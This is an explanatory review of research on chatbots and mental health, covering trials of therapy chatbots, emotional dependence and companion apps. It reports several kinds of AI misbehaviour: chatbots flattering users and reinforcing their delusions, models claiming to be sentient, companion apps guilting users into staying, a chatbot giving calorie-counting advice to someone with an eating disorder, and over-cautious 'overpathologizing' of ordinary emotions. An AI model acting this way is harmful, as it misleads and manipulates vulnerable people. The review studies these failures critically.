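As Mehta and colleagues note, it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use chatbots and have a raised risk of psychosis, and randomly give half of them a less sycophantic version while clinicians monitor everyone. Fewer or later episodes in that half would be evidence against the "new subject" explanation. To tell a cause from a trigger, researchers would also have to follow people at low risk, and record their sleep, drug use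 and early symptoms before heavy chatbot use begins. Only a few adults in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, so even a study of 100,000 people would include only a few dozen cases a year. Linking chatbot companies' usage data to health records, with users' consent, is probably the only practical way to get enough cases.

Current evidence best supports the view that chatbots can worsen or prolong delusions in some vulnerable people. In the chat logs, chatbots add to delusions as well as repeat them, which is hard to explain if chatbots are only a new subject for delusions. There is still no good evidence that they have made psychosis more common.

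The number of people who might be affected is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people at the time. The match with the Danish 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted possible symptoms whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

### Newer models and over-correction

Some newer models endorse delusions much less often, but the improvement is uneven. *DelusionEval* (2026), published in August, reports how often models showed several of the behaviours that Moore and colleagues had catalogued:

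| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% |

Google's larger model improved between versions 2.5 and 3.1, while its smallest got worse. Free or fast products often use the smaller models, so a company's best result may not apply to the chatbot people are using.

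In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human raters compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. One reported that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another praised GPT-5 for understanding that it was a machine. But a third saw GPT-5 redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in GPT-5's messages, though they had too few of its messages to compare the two models.

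A model can also be too dismissive when it challenges a delusion. In an example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a user who was neglecting sleep and food insisted that Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown real empathy. The model replied that it had only matched patterns in its training data, and it held to this when the user objected. It got perfect safety marks for not confirming the delusion, not enabling harm and stepping in both times. Across the study, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive than GPT-5.5. Dismissiveness matters because clinicians try to keep a deluded patient's trust, and flat contradiction often fails to change the belief.

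A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study distinguished validating a feeling from validating a belief. A chatbot can tell the man with the suspicious neighbours that feeling watched sounds frightening, without agreeing that anyone is watching him. It might also ask how he has been sleeping and whether someone he trusts could look at the car with him. The reviewer added that people recovering from psychosis can fear relapse so much that they monitor every change in mood, and that this anxiety can make relapse more likely. Telling them that an odd experience is fairly normal may be good care.

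Over-correction can also harm people who are not ill. *MHSafeEval* (2026) calls it "overpathologizing" when a chatbot treats ordinary emotions as symptoms. Its examples range in severity from speculating about a personality disorder to recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on thin evidence. A chatbot could respond in the same way to a widow who says she feels her husband's presence, or to someone with an unusual religious belief. This may upset them or make them stop talking about the experience to anyone.

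As with suicide alerts, such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct warnings. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a chatbot that recognised all of them but wrongly treated 1% of everyone else as ill would make about 14 mistakes for each correct warning. It would still get a perfect score on a test that only counted how often it endorsed delusions.

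## Can a chatbot do the work of a therapist?

People who say that a chatbot can do a therapist's work may mean that it reduces symptoms, can use the techniques of therapy, or can take on a therapist's responsibilities. These claims need different evidence. A self-help book can reduce symptoms without being responsible for anyone, and a trainee can use the techniques well while a supervisor remains responsible for the client.

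### The Therabot trial

Therabot is an app from Dartmouth College, built on an LLM that its developers trained further on therapy conversations selected by experts. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change what they do. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

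The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it unprompted for another four. On average they sent 260 messages on 24 days. Seven of the 210 participants dropped out, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
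|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among people who used the chatbot Therabot. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened without the app. People on the trial's waiting list improved by about half as much as users, which is common because people tend to join a depression trial when they feel particularly bad. Users' depression scores fell by more than five points on average, and a fall of five points is usually enough for a patient to notice.

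After eight weeks, Therabot's users had also improved more than people on the waiting list, by 0.79 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.63 on worries about weight. Standard deviations let researchers compare results from different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no outpatient therapy group, so his comparison depends on studies of other patients.

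Staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested Therabot under the supervision of a clinical team. Thirteen corrections is few for roughly 27,600 user messages, but at the same rate per person, a service with a million users would need about 120,000 in eight weeks. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health fully autonomously.

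### What a waiting list cannot show

Comparing Therabot's users with people on a waiting list shows roughly how the users would have done without the app, but not which part of it helped. Besides CBT, users got a daily reminder to think about how they felt, replies even in the middle of the night, and the hope that a new treatment would work. The people on the list knew they were getting nothing, and both groups rated their own symptoms. Some people on the list may also have put off looking for other help because their turn was coming, which would make the app look better than it was.

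Giving the control group another chatbot is a fairer test of the therapy itself. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a structured therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran mostly on GPT-4o. The 147 participants were not in psychiatric treatment. Some had nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks, some had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the rest had neither.

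Compared with no chatbot, ChatMind lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. More people finished all their conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). The trial gives no reason to think that ChatMind, the specialised app, worked better than ChatGPT, but it was too small to rule out a modest advantage, and ChatGPT may have used some of the same techniques without being prompted to.

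Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found two British trials that compared MYLO, a scripted problem-solving chatbot, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. MYLO did no better than ELIZA on depression or anxiety, but two trials this small could have missed a real difference in either direction.

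Some evidence, however, suggests that the use of waiting lists as controls doesn't explain the whole effect on depression. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 randomised trials and found that chatbots reduced depression about as much in trials with an active control group (0.60 standard deviations) as in trials where the control group got nothing (0.49). This doesn't isolate the effect of the therapy either, because "active" covered everything from other treatments to usual care. For anxiety, the effect against active controls was only 0.18 standard deviations and could have been zero.

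### Later trials and pooled results

The largest recent trial included human therapists. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform called Kai, weekly group therapy led by psychologists, or a waiting list. The trial ran from April to October 2025. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored about two points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than either of the other groups. On depression, they scored about two points lower than the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between groups.

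Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive than it sounds because the group therapy had not reduced anxiety significantly more than waiting, as Dolan (2026) points out in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, and many participants had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. Kai combines its chatbot with exercises, journaling and a route to human staff, so the chatbot may not account for all of the benefit. Students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, which is welcome if they no longer needed it but worrying if they still did.

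Symptoms can also improve on average while a system fails many of its users. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 US adults who used a system from the company Slingshot AI. Within ten weeks, depression symptoms fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety symptoms by 0.79, but the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders. The study had no control group, and some of those who improved would probably have done so without the system.

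Across reviews that pool many trials, results are more consistent for depression than for anxiety. The table adds *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Higher numbers mean a larger reduction in symptoms, measured in standard deviations.

| Review | Trials included | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
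| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Shao and colleagues, students, against waiting lists or minimal help | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | 0.41 | 0.44 |

A fourth review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and found a similar average effect on depression (0.46), but the margin of error included zero.

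Most of the evidence in these reviews is about older technology. Sixteen of Gong and colleagues' 29 trials tested chatbots that followed fixed rules, and eight of Yuan and colleagues' ten tested chatbots that chose from prepared replies. In Gong and colleagues' review, the more advanced systems did no better against depression than the scripted ones. The benefit shrank after treatment ended, to 0.32 for depression and to a non-significant 0.19 for anxiety. A chatbot can probably ease mild or moderate depression for some weeks, but it is still unclear how much an LLM adds.

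### Scoring a chatbot as a therapist

Supervisors often judge CBT with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which gives a session up to 66 points, with 40 as the usual threshold for competence. Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University used the scale to score 65 sessions between a chatbot and students with mild or moderate problems, such as perfectionism or a fear of giving presentations. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that each student had one 30-minute session, during which a second model tracked the time and the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to defining the problem, working on it and closing.

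In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, while human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3, just above the pass mark. The paper reports no significant difference between the chatbot and the therapists in the six best-designed studies.

The chatbot did better than the humans on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT. Suppose a student says, "If I freeze during the talk, everyone will think I'm stupid." A warm listener would acknowledge how frightening that feels. A CBT therapist would also ask what happened the last time the student froze, or what the student thinks of classmates who freeze, to help the student test the belief. The chatbot had trouble finding such beliefs and guiding people to examine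 them.

The comparison is rough because the human scores came from other studies with other clients, and the graduate students who rated the chatbot knew it was a chatbot. They also worked from transcripts, although the scale was designed for recordings. Herbener pointed out that the scale may not detect faults specific to LLMs, such as sycophancy, and that a skilful session is not necessarily effective.

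A smaller comparison favoured the human more clearly. In *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), Psychiatric News reports that a psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored higher than ChatGPT when both worked by text. But the 75 professionals and trainees who rated them read only two transcripts, according to the American Psychiatric Association, so the result depends heavily on one psychiatrist and one conversation.

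In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University compared whole counselling sessions by humans and an LLM. Seven peer counsellors spent a year refining instructions that made the LLM deliver CBT. The researchers then gave the model the clients' side of real sessions with human counsellors, and three clinical psychologists compared its sessions with the originals. The model kept to CBT more closely than the peer counsellors, who drifted into small talk and talk of their own experiences. But that talk also built a relationship with the client, and the model collaborated less and showed less understanding of the client's culture.

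In a 2025 paper, Iftikhar's team listed 15 ways in which LLM counsellors broke professional ethical standards. Some were failures of technique, such as lecturing the client or ignoring their circumstances. Others involved unfair bias or poor handling of crises. The team also described "deceptive empathy", in which a model uses phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a connection it does not have.

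A client may take a chatbot's "I understand" as a sign that the chatbot will remember the problem next week, or that someone will worry if the client stops writing. Human therapists also use stock phrases, and probably few users believe the chatbot is a person, but even a client who knows this may read the phrase that way.

### Who is responsible for the client?

A therapist has to keep confidences, answer for mistakes and arrange different care when a client needs it. In the Therabot trial, the research staff did much of this work, but some consumer chatbots have no such staff.

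In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 against standards based on guidelines that major medical institutions use for therapists (*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*). In one experiment, the models read short descriptions of people with different conditions and answered survey questions, such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. They showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

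In the other experiment, the team sent messages that showed suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or compulsions. Roughly a fifth of the general-purpose models' replies were unsuitable, and commercial therapy chatbots did worse. Human therapists answered the same messages suitably 93% of the time. Moore's team also argued that better replies would not solve the whole problem, because a therapeutic relationship requires someone with an identity and something at stake.

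The survey questions are the weaker part of the study. A model whose output is that it would not want to work with someone is predicting a questionnaire answer, and may still treat that person well in conversation. The second experiment is closer to practice, but it tested only single replies. The models are also old, and several 2026 models respond much better to suicidal users and to delusions.

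Benj Edwards noted in Ars Technica in July 2025 that the study had not looked for benefits. He contrasted it with interviews in which 19 people described mostly good experiences of using chatbots for their mental health. The two findings are compatible, since a system may help most of its users and still be unfit to be the only source of care for someone with psychosis. Nick Haber, one of Moore's co-authors, thought LLMs might have a strong future in therapy, and the team suggested supporting roles such as helping to train therapists or prompting people to keep a journal. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers who tested Kai also see it as an addition to care or an early step.

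### When people do not want a machine's sympathy

People can like a chatbot's message and still feel uneasy about its source. In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced that it had let volunteers use GPT-3 to draft replies to about 4,000 people in distress. Recipients rated these messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and replies came twice as fast. But Morris wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he said, and Koko withdrew the feature.

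Many readers were angry that Koko had apparently experimented on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris replied that no one had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3 and that the messages disclosed the bot's role. He published no figures on how many users objected, so the episode is better evidence of how the public reacted than of how Koko's users felt.

Controlled experiments have since found the same pattern. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Replies were labeled as human or AI regardless of their actual source. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when either kind of reply was labeled as AI.

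Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants read LLM-written replies that the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive. Some chose to wait much longer for a human reply even though they could have had an AI reply immediately. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a human had used AI, which fits what Morris described.

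A well-written reply can keep its advantage even when readers know an AI wrote it. In experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), people who read replies addressed to someone else rated the AI's as more compassionate than those of human helpers, even when they knew which was which. People may find such replies less comforting when they are the ones seeking help. Therabot's users also knew they were talking to software, and they reported a bond similar to the one patients report with human therapists. But they had volunteered for a chatbot trial, which people who find the idea repellent probably wouldn't do.

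In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) asked 32 young Australians what they would want from such a system. The participants tried Mia, a chatbot originally built for professionals in youth mental health services. Some gave it vague or difficult problems to see whether it would break. Participants wanted a warm tone and ordinary language, but they wanted the chatbot to support clinicians, not replace them. One doubted that a chatbot's advice could match the complexity of young people's problems.

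The young people in the workshops cared just as much about seeing how the system worked. They liked being able to check how Mia had interpreted their words, why it recommended something and what research supported it. They also wanted to know where their data went. Some worried that a prediction of worsening mental health could itself upset people and put them off getting help. Most still thought that hiding the prediction would be wrong, and one said they would be annoyed if clinicians could see an assessment that they could not. They suggested using a chatbot to find the right service, prepare for an appointment and explain treatments. The workshops only considered chatbots within a mental health service, so they provide little evidence of what young people want from ChatGPT at home.

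### Tessa and Woebot

Tessa was a scripted chatbot for preventing eating disorders, designed by researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, it reduced concern about weight and shape. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa online. In spring 2023, the association announced that it would close its human helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, but keep Tessa available.

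In May, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and weigh herself regularly, although she had told it about her eating disorder. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline within days. The trial had tested only prepared replies, but Cass, the company that ran the software, had since added generative AI. The trial's result, even if sound, no longer applied to the software people were using. NEDA said it had not known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

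NEDA learned of the problem because a user posted screenshots. Diel and colleagues concluded in a 2026 review that little is known about how often mental health chatbots harm people. The therapy trials cannot fill that gap, partly because Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment and Herbener's team excluded students with severe distress. The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. A serious harm that affects one user in a thousand would probably not occur among Therabot's 106 users, but it would affect a thousand people in a service with a million users.

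Woebot, a cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) chatbot that used replies written in advance by people, shut down on 30 June 2025. About 1.5 million people had used it since 2017. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for marketing it as a treatment. She also said that AI was advancing faster than the FDA, which had no settled way to assess the large language models that the company wanted to use. General-purpose chatbots, which are not marketed as treatments, did not need FDA approval to talk to people about depression.

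## Do users become emotionally dependent, and what happens when the system changes?

When Woebot closed, its users lost a set of exercises and prewritten replies. Someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for two years may feel they have lost a partner when it shuts down. Others who use the same product just as often would hardly miss it.

### Measuring dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a system for comfort or company that distresses the user when something interrupts it, or that displaces other support. In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used four questionnaires:

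| Scale | Range | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling isolated |
| Socialisation | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress when separated from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive, compulsive use with harmful consequences |

Loneliness and social contact need separate scales because somebody with a busy social life can still feel isolated.

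Hours of use are easier to record than emotional dependence, but they are a poor measure of it. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT for three hours a day may not mind an outage, while someone who sends ten messages at midnight may be unable to sleep without them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. More intensive users reported higher well-being, but people who used chatbots mainly for company reported lower well-being. Researchers could also take the chatbot away and see who struggles, though the people who would struggle most are unlikely to volunteer.

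Strong dependence seems uncommon among users of general-purpose chatbots. After a week of daily use, Fang and colleagues' participants averaged only 1.45 on a five-point dependence scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which was still about 1.2 million people. The share is probably higher on companion apps, where people go for company.

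### From fifteen minutes to four weeks

A short chat can ease loneliness. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), online participants spent 15 minutes talking to a GPT-3 chatbot, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human conversation. They rose from 41.2 to 46.1 after doing nothing and didn't change significantly after YouTube. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, partly because the researchers had excluded about half of their recruits, most of them because of one confusing question. The results held when they included those people.

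In a second experiment, people who chatted with an AI companion every day for a week also became less lonely. A third suggested that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. But the 15-minute experiment measured loneliness immediately after the chat, and participants may have been just as lonely again by the next morning.

In the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the season.

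People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact. Fang and colleagues first reported that voice users were less dependent than text users, but their revised abstract reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. The trial randomised those conditions, but participants chose how long to chat.

In a companion study, Phang and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small minority of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of both studies, notes that greater dependence was especially common among people who chatted for longer.

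### Are lonely people seeking out chatbots?

A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness can arise in two very different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey of 1,000 adults finds this:

| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a companion chatbot (200) | 100 | 100 |
| Does not (800) | 100 | 700 |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 use a chatbot. Half of the users are lonely, compared with one in eight of the others. One explanation is that 200 people were already lonely and half of them tried a chatbot, compared with 100 of the 800 who weren't lonely. In that case, the chatbots had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Another is that only 125 people were lonely at first, and they were no more likely than anyone else to try a chatbot. Then only 25 of the users were already lonely, and the chatbots made another 75 lonely.

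Surveying the same people before and after would distinguish these two explanations, because the first starts with 200 lonely people and the second with 125. The results can still mislead if something else happens between the surveys, such as a divorce that makes someone lonely and also leads them to use a chatbot. Random assignment addresses this, because divorces should be about equally common in both groups. Researchers can give chatbots to new users or take them away from existing ones.

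Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a very supportive chatbot or write one sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that after two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

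A much larger French trial had a worse result. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A trial this large can detect very small changes, so the typical participant may not have become much lonelier. People who talk to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to may also get less from it than people who want to.

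*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about half of what is conventionally considered a small effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

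About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend. Some people in the two-week group said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The effect on loneliness did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI before, but it was larger for those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall. The break made no significant difference to mood, but everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the mood of a more dependent group might have changed.

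### A year of companionship

The longer studies were observational. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Chatbot use may increase emotional isolation, and feeling disconnected may increase chatbot use, though Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

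For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being at the second. But heavy users tended to remain so, and people who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Because the researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, they couldn't tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or whether people who had lost friends kept using chatbots.

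Confiding in a chatbot may not help the way confiding in a friend does. Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Among people who used chatbots this way, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI.

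The survey cannot establish that chatbot use lowers well-being, because participants answered it only once. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations with high disclosure, and people with such thoughts would probably report low well-being with or without a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the low well-being may come first. The link between disclosure and lower well-being also depended on how companionship was measured. It appeared among the 11.8% of participants who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but not when the researchers identified companionship from words such as "friend" or "partner", which about half of all participants used.

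The randomised trials deserve more weight than either survey. They suggest that the relief people feel from a pleasant chat does not make them less lonely over several weeks, and that regular use may make some people slightly lonelier. None lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use.

### How design can feed dependence

The constant availability that Reddit users valued in Huang and colleagues' study can also change whom people turn to first. Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. worrying about a medical test can get a reply from an app in seconds, but would have to wait until morning to talk to a friend. By then the worry may have eased enough that they never mention it.

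When a system remembers past conversations, a user doesn't have to explain again who their late brother was. This also makes leaving harder, because the user would have to tell a rival app or a new friend everything from the beginning.

Many companion apps express affection in the first person. A chatbot may greet a user with "I missed you", although the model does no computing between messages. De Freitas and colleagues quote an app-store claim that Replika "genuinely cares about you". They also note that companions can open a conversation with questions such as "Are you mad at me?" Fang and colleagues cite research in which users who depended on Replika often believed it had needs and emotions that they had to look after. A user who believes this may keep returning out of guilt.

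*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and two colleagues, examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. Five sometimes tried to keep the user talking, in more than a third of cases on average. The apps made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or wrote as if the user needed permission to leave. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can function without such messages.

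In follow-up experiments, the manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app. The experiments did not measure dependence. Staying for a few more messages out of irritation isn't dependence, but a lonely person who hears the same plea every night might respond differently.

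There is little direct evidence that any one of these features causes dependence. In Fang and colleagues' study, a more emotionally expressive voice did not make people more dependent, but participants used the assistant for an average of only five minutes a day, and it didn't pose as a partner.

### Break prompts and reminders

OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Since November 2025, a New York law has required companion services to tell users at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for minors, which must also suggest taking a break.

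A three-hour timer would miss many of the people it is meant for. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the timer would rarely, if ever, have gone off, even for the people who were most dependent at the end of the trial. Someone who relies on a chatbot every night may use it for only twenty minutes at a time.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human have a different problem, since nearly all users already know this. In the labelling experiments described earlier, people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI, so a notice in the middle of a painful conversation could remove some of the comfort. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that such notices could deepen the distress of isolated people, some of whom confide in a chatbot precisely because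 it isn't human. They draw on related research, not on a trial of the notices themselves.

The 15-minute experiment provides some evidence against it, since people who knew they were talking to an AI still became less lonely. A reminder probably does the least harm at the start of a conversation, or when a user asks whether the chatbot loves them.

Developers can also change how a model replies. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it trained the model to encourage contact with other people. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They judged the model's answers, not the effect on users, who may ignore the encouragement.

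A complete break is better supported by evidence, but Zhao and colleagues needed payments and blocking software to achieve one. Companion apps might do more for their lonely users by introducing them to one another, since texting a stranger helped more than talking to a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend in Li's student trial.

### When the companion changes

The company behind an AI companion can change its model, hidden instructions or stored notes overnight while the name, picture and chat history stay the same. An ordinary software update could therefore harm a user who depends on the companion.

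In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had been affectionate for years began to change the subject. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources for distressed members. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

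De Freitas and other colleagues later studied users' reactions to the change, which the company saw as the removal of one feature from the same product. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version.

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people, though many of them may have preferred its writing rather than been attached to it.

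Keeping GPT-4o available would also have been hazardous. It was the model involved in the sycophantic update of April 2025, the Raine lawsuit and most of the identifiable chat logs of people with delusions. The warmth that users missed may have been hard to separate from the flattery.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Earlier that year, it had settled several lawsuits from families who alleged that its chatbots had pushed teenagers to self-harm and suicide. Its assets included people's most private conversations. State attorneys general said that more than 21 million American accounts had chat histories, and that 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

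The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the sale, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The company also tried to keep secret who was backing one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The judge made disclosure a condition of the bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

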